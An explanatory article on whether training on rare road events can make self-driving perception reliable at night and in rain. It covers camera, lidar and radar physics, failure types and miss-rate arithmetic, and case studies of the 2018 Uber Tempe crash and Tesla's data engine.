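# Can training on rare road events make self-driving perception reliable at night and in rain?

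## How a self-driving car sees, and why rare events, darkness and rain are different problems

A self-driving car senses its surroundings and steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human input. People commonly use the term for both driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times, and automated driving, in which no human stands ready to take over, as in a robotaxi. Both rely on perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its obstacles. Developers build perception from machine-learning models trained on recorded driving.

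The models fail most often on things that rarely appear in the recordings. Developers usually respond with a process called the data engine, in which they look for failures across a fleet of cars, collect and label similar examples, retrain the model and send out the new version. Some corrections are issued as safety recalls, in which a manufacturer formally corrects a defect, often with a software update. Many in the industry expect that repeating this process enough times will make perception reliable. That is less certain at night and in rain, because some problems there arise before any model receives the data.

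### From sensor to decision

A camera focuses light onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels, and a processor turns their readings into a colour image. The camera captures more detail than any other sensor on the car, and it is the only one that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. A single image doesn't record distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry.

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each echo gives one point in space, and the points together form a three-dimensional point cloud. Most automotive lidars use infrared light at a wavelength of 905 nanometres, and most others use 1,550 nanometres, according to the *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023). Radar does something similar with radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures an object's speed as well as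 its distance and direction, but its picture is coarse. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that radio waves can also bounce around reflective surroundings and make radar detect obstacles that do not exist, called ghost targets. Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one description of the scene.

A trained model then interprets the data. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches labels that people or other software have attached to the recordings. On the road, a detector outputs a box around each object, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Another type of model assigns a class to every pixel, which shows where the car has free space to drive. The system passes on only detections that clear a threshold. A lower threshold lets through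 more wrong detections, while a higher one rejects more correct ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) explains the consequences for a lidar detector. A wrong detection that gets through can make the vehicle brake or steer unnecessarily, and when a correct detection of a car is rejected, the planning software never receives it.

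Tracking software links detections from moment to moment and estimates where each road user is heading. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control software turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Tang, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *HERMES* that such a chain loses information at each handover and that errors compound from one stage to the next. Some developers therefore prefer end-to-end models, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions.

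Engineers score perception by its detection rate, the share of real objects that a system finds, and its miss rate, the share it fails to find. The false positive rate is the share of harmless road surface or objects that the system reports as a hazard. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object reduces misses but raises false positives. Average precision summarizes, on a scale from 0 to 100%, how well a detector finds objects without false alarms across all thresholds. Evaluators decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit by its "intersection over union", which is the region it shares with the true box divided by the region the two cover together. Patel and Jung, for instance, require at least 0.5 for a car. In pixel labelling, the average of this measure over all classes is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Anomaly segmentation is a separate task, in which a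 model marks the pixels or lidar points that belong to none of the classes it was trained on.

### Darkness

Photons reach a camera's sensor at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the actual count varies by about the square root of N. This variation, called noise, is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, which is enough to hide a dark coat against a dark road. A camera can compensate for low light by lengthening the exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or by amplifying the reading, which also amplifies the noise.

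The light that a headlight throws on an object falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian at 80 metres receives a quarter of the light that one at 40 metres does, even in the middle of the beam. The more distant pedestrian also covers a quarter as many pixels. Glare from an oncoming headlight is a problem of too much light. A camera exposure short enough for the headlight leaves an unlit person beside it black, while one long enough for the person turns the area around the headlight white.

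Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so darkness has little effect on them, but it can make objects much harder to detect in camera images. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of all three sensors in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They drove a white compact car towards the sensors from 20 metres away, in daytime lighting and in complete darkness. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on BDD100K, a large public collection of road scenes, and applied it to the camera images. In darkness, its confidence scores fell well below the daytime ones and it often missed the car altogether, although nearly half of the training data showed night scenes.

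That result suggests that a large share of night images in the training data is not enough to solve the problem. Part of the loss may come from unfamiliar lighting, because the blacked-out hall was lit only by the vehicle's own lights, while much ordinary night driving takes place on lamp-lit streets. The result therefore does not show that the images held too little light to use.

### Rain

Rain affects each sensor differently. For a camera, the worst effect can come from a single drop on the lens, which Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, describe as enough to incapacitate a camera of any resolution. Falling rain also lowers contrast and softens edges. At night, a wet road acts like a mirror, so every lamp and traffic signal appears twice. The road also reflects the car's headlight beam forward instead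 of back to the camera, which makes lane markings harder to see.

Puddles do the same to a laser beam. In the Ingolstadt hall, the lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground when it was dry and about 8,000 in rain. It also recorded points close to the sensor where there were only droplets. Rain weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the loss grows with distance. Zhang and colleagues put the loss at about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77-gigahertz radar in heavy rain, and about 35 for a 905-nanometre lidar in comparably poor visibility. At those rates, an echo from an object 100 metres away keeps about 63% of its power with radar and about 20% with lidar.

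Radar copes best. Sezgin and colleagues found that it registered the approaching car with many data points in every condition, though it also detected raindrops out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 in heavy rain. Reviews of the field agree on the ranking. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates performance in rain as poor for cameras, medium for lidar and high for radar; at night it rates lidar and radar equally and cameras lower. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives lower ratings on two points, rating cameras poor at night and lidar poor in bad weather, a category that includes fog and snow. However, radar provides the least information about what an object is, so fusing it with other sensors can reveal that something is in the road without showing whether it is a person or a sign.

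The ranking of these effects is more certain than their exact size. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which ordinary rain in the air barely weakened a lidar's signal, while water on the lidar's window cut it by a quarter to a half. Artificial rain adds further uncertainty. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a German outdoor rain rig set to 50 millimetres an hour delivered about 31, and that in one climate chamber lidar returns from a target partly recovered at the heaviest setting, apparently because the nozzles had changed.

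Rain can push a sensor beyond its limits even when nothing in it is broken. Safety engineers treat such cases under ISO 21448, and faults such as a failed laser diode under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off a hazardous reaction in a system with no defect. They can also keep the car out of those circumstances by narrowing its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, light and weather in which it is meant to operate. For instance, an automated shuttle at the University of Michigan stopped running whenever rain or snow required continuous use of the windscreen wipers.

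### The long tail

People usually call a road event an edge case if it is rare or strange, such as debris on a motorway, a bicycle on a rack behind a car or a child running after a ball. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman proposes a more useful definition, in which an edge case is anything that is missing from the training data or appears there too rarely, however common it is on the road. Winter parkas are an edge case for a system trained only on data recorded in summer. The long tail is the very large number of road situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety.

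*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American robotaxi company Waymo, gives a rough estimate of how rare long-tail scenarios are. An automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs found 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, that met the paper's criteria for such scenarios. Human reviewers kept some 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the total, which is roughly one mile in 3,000. The criteria cover construction zones, cut-ins, pedestrians, debris and more, so any single kind of object is far rarer.

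Darkness and rain are common. Night covers about half of all hours, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that precipitation falls 11% of the time worldwide. Tang and colleagues nonetheless list low light and bad weather among long-tail challenges. Grouping them with rare events has some statistical basis, because both can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data a model was trained on. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: an object of an unseen class, such as a kangaroo; an unusual example of a familiar class, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar; and a familiar object whose appearance has changed with the light or the weather. Debris is an example of the first kind, and the bicycle on the rack is an example of the second. Darkness and rain produce the third, which researchers address with domain adaptation,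 adjusting a model trained in one condition, such as daylight, to work in another, such as night.

In rain, a car may also encounter things missing from its training data. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

### Three kinds of failure

The child running after a ball doesn't fit any of Li and colleagues' categories. A model may have learned to recognize both children and balls well, and the danger lies in what the car does next. Sorting failures by where they arise in the chain helps us decide which ones training can fix.

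An unlearned object is one that the sensors record clearly but the model misreads or ignores. In principle, more examples can fix this, because the sensor data already contains the information needed to recognize the object. In practice, there may be too many kinds of unusual objects to collect examples of them all. Koopman considers the number infinite for practical purposes, and the supplier Mobileye has argued mathematically that more data alone cannot be enough.

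If the light from a pedestrian is so weak that it disappears in the camera's noise, no procedure can recover the pedestrian from that frame. Labelling thousands of such frames will at best teach a model to guess, which causes false alarms. The remedies are physical, such as stronger headlights, a more sensitive camera, a different sensor, a wiper or a lower speed. Koopman writes that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle marks something it was under-trained on. Sensor physics is a reason to reject that conclusion, because a camera with no defects can still record too little light for any model to detect a pedestrian.

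Many night and rain images, however, do not reach this limit. They contain a faint but usable signal in a form that was rare in the model's training data, so more examples should help. Simulated examples help only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the physics. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of driving in bad weather, notes that bad weather in the simulator CARLA mainly alters the camera images and leaves the lidar and radar data idealised.

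In a wrong response, the car detects the object correctly but then drives badly. More pictures of the object won't help. A new rule in the planner might, or, if the planner is a learned model, examples of good driving in that situation. One specialist interviewed by Tech Brew (2026) thought general vision algorithms "do a pretty good job" with odd sights, but said edge cases that require reasoning about human behaviour were trickier. With end-to-end models, a wrong response is harder to distinguish from a detection failure, because a model that outputs only a trajectory gives investigators no list of objects to check.

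### Miss rates and harm

How much any of these failures matters depends on how often the occasion for it arises. A simple product captures this:

harmful failures per mile = encounters per mile × miss rate × chance that a miss causes harm

It is a shortened form of a calculation used in safety engineering. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the ISO 21448 version, which multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that it leads to a dangerous scenario, that nobody can control the outcome and that the harm is severe. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) similarly multiplies the likelihood of a scenario by the probability of hazardous behaviour within it. For a wrong response, the share of encounters that the car mishandles replaces the miss rate.

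The terms change with conditions, so the calculation must be done separately for each condition and the results weighted by exposure, as *The missing link* (2021) does for perception errors. In an invented example, a car meets a piece of debris once every 10,000 miles, both by day and at night. It misses 1% of the pieces by day and 10% at night, and one miss in 20 causes harm.

| Invented example | Day | Night |
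|---|---|---|
| Encounters per mile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a miss causes harm | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful failures | 1 per 20 million miles | 1 per 2 million miles |

If the fleet drives 80% of its miles by day, it has about one harmful failure per 7 million miles, and 71% of these failures happen at night. Retraining that halves the daytime miss rate would reduce total failures by 14%, while halving the night miss rate would reduce them by 36%. But if the night misses are caused by a weak signal, retraining may not be able to halve them, however much is done.

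The same arithmetic shows why a 99% benchmark score means little on its own. If the score means that a detector misses 1% of objects, and a car in a city encounters an assumed five pedestrians per mile, the detector misses one pedestrian every 20 miles. For an object that appears once in a million miles, it makes one miss every 100 million miles. Detection scores for such rare objects are also hard to measure, and proving a low rate of serious crashes on the road takes a very large number of miles.

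A confidence score that is reliable in one condition also can't be assumed to be reliable in another. Patel and Jung chose a confidence setting that kept wrong detections within a limit in clear weather, then applied it unchanged to recordings in rain. When they counted individual frames, the detector exceeded some of the limits they had set in advance, even though a common measure of how well its uncertainty scores separated right from wrong detections did not decline. But successive frames of one drive are nearly identical. When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough sequences to show that the detector met any of the limits, even in the conditions for which they had chosen the setting.

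## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

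The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report describes a prototype that Uber changed substantially within months, so the crash doesn't show how current systems perform. But people still often attribute the crash to missing training data, and the car's recordings make it possible to test that explanation.

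### How the software predicted movement

The car had one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if unknown, "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier recorded positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

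According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without them, the software could not work out where the object was heading, so it relied on the goal or assumed that the object was standing still. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems, says this loss is why the system could not predict Herzberg's path correctly and give a collision warning.

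The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right lane at 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

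| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
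| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The plan 1.5 seconds before impact was to pass her on the right, but she was walking that way, into the car's planned path. The car had slowed a little by then, but only for a turn at the next junction, and it hit her at 39 mph.

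### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within the same limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking might have reduced the force of the impact.

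According to the NTSB, the system alerted the operator only when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead states that the alert came as soon as suppression began.

Besides the delay, the car had a limit on how quickly braking could build up, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognized the emergency. A simple calculation suggests that even if it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. To avoid the collision within either set of limits, the software had to predict her path sooner.

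The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could not activate because Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize between their commands.

The operator, the remaining safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

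The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In separate findings, the agency criticized the driving system's faults, including its failure to classify Herzberg or predict her path. Visual Expert, a commentary website, objects that the list of causes omits these faults.

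### The part darkness played

Early discussion of the crash focused on darkness. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written before the investigation finished, mentions reports that the lighting had prevented detection. It tested several object detectors on dashcam footage Uber had released.

Darkness did affect the cameras. In footage from the dashcam and the driving system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Her shoes appear first, then the rims of the bicycle wheels. By then, radar had been detecting her for more than 3 seconds. This fits the Ingolstadt hall tests, where darkness hurt camera detection far more than lidar or radar. The system used all three sensors for classification, so a clearer camera image might have helped it settle on a label. But it did not need the camera to detect that an object was there.

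The footage also makes the street look darker than it was. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The test shows that there was enough light to see a pedestrian from that distance, but it doesn't show how soon an ordinary driver would have reacted, because the police driver was going only 5 mph and knew what to look for. The road was dry on the night of the crash, so the case provides no evidence about rain.

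### What more labelled examples would have changed

Covering the investigation, the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported that the car "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that Uber had not programmed the system to classify a jaywalker. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats the problem as a shortage of accident recordings. It generates accident scenes in the CARLA simulator, adds them to the training data for two object detectors and runs the detectors on the Uber footage.

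The system already had a label for pedestrians, so it did not need one for "jaywalkers". Jaywalking describes where a person is walking, which is a matter for path prediction. The NTSB report is inconsistent on this point. One passage says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. The later analysis says the system could identify pedestrians but did not predict that they would jaywalk, which fits better with the rest of the report's description of the software.

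People crossing away from crosswalks were not rare either. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers and that their training covered the situation. People pushing bicycles across the road at night were presumably less common. A shortage of such examples in Uber's training data may explain the unstable label, but nobody has shown this, and the NTSB does not report how many examples the data contained.

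With more examples, the model could have learned to label Herzberg as a pedestrian from the first lidar detection and keep that label. The software would then have retained her earlier positions and could have predicted that she was crossing perhaps 4 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop without emergency braking.

But this depends on how the people preparing the data labelled someone pushing a bicycle. If they had chosen "bicyclist", more examples might have made the label stable without correcting the prediction of her path. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently labelled her a "bicycle" but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane while she was walking across it.

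Even a much better model would sometimes have changed its label for the pedestrian. Suppose it updated the label ten times a second, with an independent 5% chance of changing it each time. It would keep the same label for two seconds only 36% of the time, and every change would erase the tracking history again. Retraining on people with bicycles would also do little for someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley. If the software kept the history through label changes, it would have a record of movement for all of these people.

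More training examples would not have changed the rules for emergency braking, switched the Volvo system back on or made the operator watch the road. Of the three kinds of failure, the crash mainly involved a possible gap in learning and a wrong response. A weak signal affected the cameras, but that does not explain why the car failed to act on what its radar and lidar had detected.

### Avoiding an obstacle without naming it

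A car can avoid hitting an obstacle without identifying it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that collision avoidance requires only the obstacle's distance, within known error margins, and a line on the road that the car cannot safely cross because of the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (2022) makes the same argument for a separate safety layer, which would use simpler, verifiable methods to catch a learned perception system's dangerous mistakes.

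Herzberg entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact, so a system that only checked for objects in that lane would have reacted just 0.3 seconds earlier than Uber's did. To react sooner, it would have needed to account for her movement. Lidar had been recording her position since 5.2 seconds before impact, and a person walks more than a metre in a second. Comparing successive positions could have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, whatever label the software gave her.

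The main difficulty is false alarms. A car that brakes for every unidentified lidar return may brake for exhaust fumes, spray or raindrops. Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid such errors. Labels also help predict movement, since a child at the kerb, unlike a post, may step into the road. Braking for unidentified objects therefore works best as a backup to classification, and only when a sensor receives a clear enough signal from the obstacle. Researchers test a related skill through anomaly segmentation.

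### Would the Volvo's own brakes have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated how its factory system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

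The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is a significant assumption at night. It had the system detect Herzberg at 50 metres, when she was within radar range and in view of the camera. At 44 mph, that is about 2.5 seconds before impact, but the real car's cameras did not show her until about half a second later. Those cameras were not Volvo's, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the factory system might have had less time to identify her than the simulation allowed, though possibly still enough to brake.

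Physical tests give some support to the idea that the car's factory safety system could have helped. In a closed-course replica of the crash cited by the NTSB, the British organization Thatcham Research drove a standard 2017 Volvo XC90 at the Uber car's speed towards a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the Uber car was travelling. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, a more cautious conclusion than Volvo's figures might suggest.

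### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and added a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department.

Uber changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber's own system no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake hard to reduce the force of a crash even if it could not prevent one. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber told the NTSB that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

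Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. This was Uber's own test on a crash it had already studied. The new version included changes besides those described to investigators, and the result does not separate the effect of better classification from that of better path prediction.

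## Tesla's data engine: learning the bicycle on the car rack

In April 2019, a year after the Tempe crash, the US carmaker Tesla held an investor event called Autonomy Day. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, explained that when a car had a bicycle on the back, Tesla's detector reported two road users, a car and a bicycle. According to an unofficial transcript by pharath, *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, he called this "kind of correct" because both objects were there. But the planner needed to treat them as one, since the bicycle could only go where the car went.

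Tesla's engineers took a few images that showed the mistake and searched the fleet of customers' cars for similar ones. People labelled each car and its bicycle as a single car, and Tesla retrained the detector on the new images. Karpathy said this had "sort of fixed that problem", but he gave no error rate from before or after.

### How the data engine works

The loop starts with a model trained on a first set of labelled images, which may be a random sample. Random samples mostly show cars driving straight along a highway, so the model learns little about anything else. Karpathy gave the example of a model that predicted straight lane lines on a curved residential road.

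To find such errors, Tesla puts triggers in its cars, which are software that selects which moments to upload. A trigger may fire when the model is uncertain, when the driver takes over, or when the scene resembles something the engineers are looking for. In a patent application, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, Karpathy describes a trigger that scores an intermediate result from the car's neural network to help determine whether the car sends the data.

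Engineers use the uploaded failures as tests for later versions of the model. They also collect many similar examples from the fleet to train on. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla did this for partly hidden stop signs by training a small detector on images it already had and sending it to the fleet, which sent back tens of thousands of new images.

Someone then has to label the images. Electrek (2021) reported that Tesla had hired thousands of people to do this. Sometimes the recording provides the label. To teach a model to predict when another car would cut in, Tesla collected clips in which a car had changed lanes. Software then marked the moments before each lane change, which produced about half a million training images without human labelling.

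Tesla first tests a retrained model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions in customers' cars without affecting the driving. In one clip, the cut-in model wrongly predicted that a car near the lane line would move over. Tesla added such false alarms and the cut-ins the model had missed to the training data, then repeated the process. Once the balance between the two kinds of error was good enough, Tesla let the model influence the driving.

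### The figures from 2021

Karpathy described a much larger run of the same process at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2021. Tesla wanted its cameras to measure the distance, speed and acceleration of other road users without radar. The figures below come from two accounts of the talk, TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*.

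| Part of the process | Figure |
|---|---|
| Triggers written by hand | 221 |
| Rounds of shadow mode and retraining | 7 |
| Video clips | 1 million, each 10 seconds long |
| Labelled objects | 6 billion |
| Size of the dataset | 1.5 petabytes |

The accounts agree, though TechTalks says only that there were more than 200 triggers. NVIDIA, whose processors Tesla used for training, reports the same number of clips and dataset size.

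The count of 6 billion objects must include the same objects many times over, because it works out at 6,000 per clip, far more than a car could pass in 10 seconds. NVIDIA puts the recording rate at 36 frames per second, which would mean about 17 labels at each moment across all eight cameras. The clips add up to only about 2,800 hours of driving, which a million cars could record in 10 seconds, so the selection of the clips mattered more than their total length.

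Some triggers detected tunnel entrances and exits or cars with objects on top. Others fired when two cameras, or the cameras and the radar, gave conflicting results. To label the clips, Tesla used neural networks too slow to run in a car, along with radar data and human corrections. Unlike software driving a car in real time, the labeling software could use later frames as well as earlier ones, so it could keep track of a vehicle that briefly disappeared in a cloud of dust or snow.

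### Failures that nobody uploads

The bicycle on the rack suited this method well because the camera recorded it clearly, engineers could describe the problem in a few words, and a large fleet encountered it often. The error also showed up in the detector's output as an extra object. Karpathy argued that Tesla's progress on rare cases would be proportional to how often its cars encountered them, which gave it an advantage over companies with smaller fleets. He listed driving on wet roads at night among the situations the network could learn from more images.

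But a car that encounters a situation collects it for training only if a trigger fires. If the camera records almost nothing of a pedestrian on a dark road, the model may predict an empty road with high confidence. A trigger that reads the same network might pick up faint signs of the pedestrian that the final output leaves out, but only if the camera recorded any.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet passes 1,000 objects that its model misidentifies and another 1,000 that it doesn't detect at all. Triggers fire for half of the misidentified objects but only 2% of the undetected ones, so Tesla would receive 500 examples of the first kind and 20 of the second. Retraining on them would mainly reduce misidentification. Tests built from the same uploads would also overstate the model's performance, because they would contain so few of the undetected objects.

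Engineers can write triggers for conditions they already know are difficult, such as tunnels. When someone at CVPR asked whether software could generate the triggers, Karpathy said it would be very hard, because a person first has to sense that tunnels are a problem. Mobileye proposes searching for such classes of failure automatically.

The driver can reveal some of the objects that the software misses. In *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers*, McLellan (2021) explains that Tesla's software runs in the background even when a person is driving, so it can detect when the driver brakes and it would not have. This works because the driver sees the road independently of the cameras. However, drivers also brake for other reasons, and they don't always need to react to an object that the software has missed. Darkness and heavy rain also make it harder for drivers to see, so this signal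 is probably weakest in the conditions where it is most needed.

Another sensor can also reveal something the cameras missed. If radar detects an object ahead and the cameras do not, as happened at first in the Tempe crash, the disagreement can trigger an upload. Some uploads will be false alarms caused by radar's ghost targets, but people can check them later.

### What Tesla lost with radar

Tesla began selling cars without radar in 2021. Karpathy said at CVPR that the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". A viewer's notes on the talk, *Tesla Vision*, say that reflections from manhole covers had triggered emergency braking, that bridges had caused cars to slow for no reason, and that the radar lost track of the vehicle ahead under hard braking. In one case, the older system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 metres, while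 the camera-only system began slowing at 180 metres.

According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla also reported that the new system had a higher detection rate than the old one and that more of its detections were correct. But McLellan warned that Karpathy might have picked favourable examples, since he was unlikely to show one in which radar did better.

The crash data available at the time could not settle the matter. The *Tesla Vision* notes give a rate of one crash per 5 million miles for the older system and no rate for the new one, which had covered 1.7 million miles on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. At the old rate, we would expect about a third of a crash over that distance, so even zero crashes would have been weak evidence of improvement.

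Removing radar also affected the data engine, because a car without radar cannot flag disagreements between radar and cameras. Tesla still used radar readings from older cars to label data, but each new car without radar reduced the share of the fleet that could supply them. Tesla could also compare one camera with another, or a new model with an old one, though these comparisons rely entirely on camera images. If an unlit pedestrian is too dark for one camera, the others will probably miss the pedestrian too.

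### Are cameras enough?

Karpathy began his argument for relying on cameras by noting that people drive using their eyes, without lasers. He said a neural network can estimate distance in some of the ways people do, by comparing different views of a scene or by using the typical size of a vehicle. Tesla had reconstructed a street in 3D from six seconds of video. It had also trained a network to estimate distances from camera images, using radar measurements as the correct answers.

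Karpathy also argued that self-driving cars need excellent vision whatever other sensors they have. Roads are designed for people who can see, and a few lidar points may not show whether an object is a plastic bag or a tyre. Cameras can also show whether a cyclist is looking back before changing lanes. He called lidar a "crutch" that lets companies produce impressive demonstrations without solving the harder problem of visual recognition. At CVPR he added that systems using lidar depend on detailed maps, which he thought would be impossible to maintain everywhere.

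These are good reasons to develop better vision, but they do not show that cameras are enough. A car can avoid a tyre without identifying it, and lidar can detect one in the dark without a stored map. The comparison with human drivers has limits because people also see poorly in the dark.

Many researchers, including Geiger in *Driving with Attention*, prefer to combine sensors. Posner, in *Under the Radar*, also sees radar as a good complement to other sensors, but he says its noise and false signals make it very hard to use, which supports part of Tesla's complaint.

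Tesla's comparison showed, at most, that its new camera system was better than its own older combination of cameras and radar. It did not test the cameras against better radar or better sensor fusion. At night, radar or lidar helps mainly because it does not fail for the same reasons as a camera, and more training images cannot give a camera system that independence. US regulators later investigated Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust.

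### End-to-end training and FSD v15

Tesla's current driver assistance system is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 12 introduced end-to-end neural networks, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, says FSD still uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar or high-definition maps.

End-to-end training lets a network learn from what a driver did instead of from labelled objects. Tesla was already doing a version of this in 2019, when it trained a network to predict a path through an intersection from the paths customers had taken. Nobody has to decide whether a car with a bicycle on its rack counts as one object or two, because the network only has to learn how to drive near it. But the network learns little about avoiding an obstacle from a recording of a driver who did not see it or did not need to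 react to it.

Tesla began releasing the latest version, FSD v15, to US customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a wider release in December. Drivers must still watch the road at all times. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into a form the rest of the network can use. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos, so the fleet is no longer its only source of unusual scenes. Tesla also promises better detection of debris, small animals and potholes, and better speed control in bad weather.

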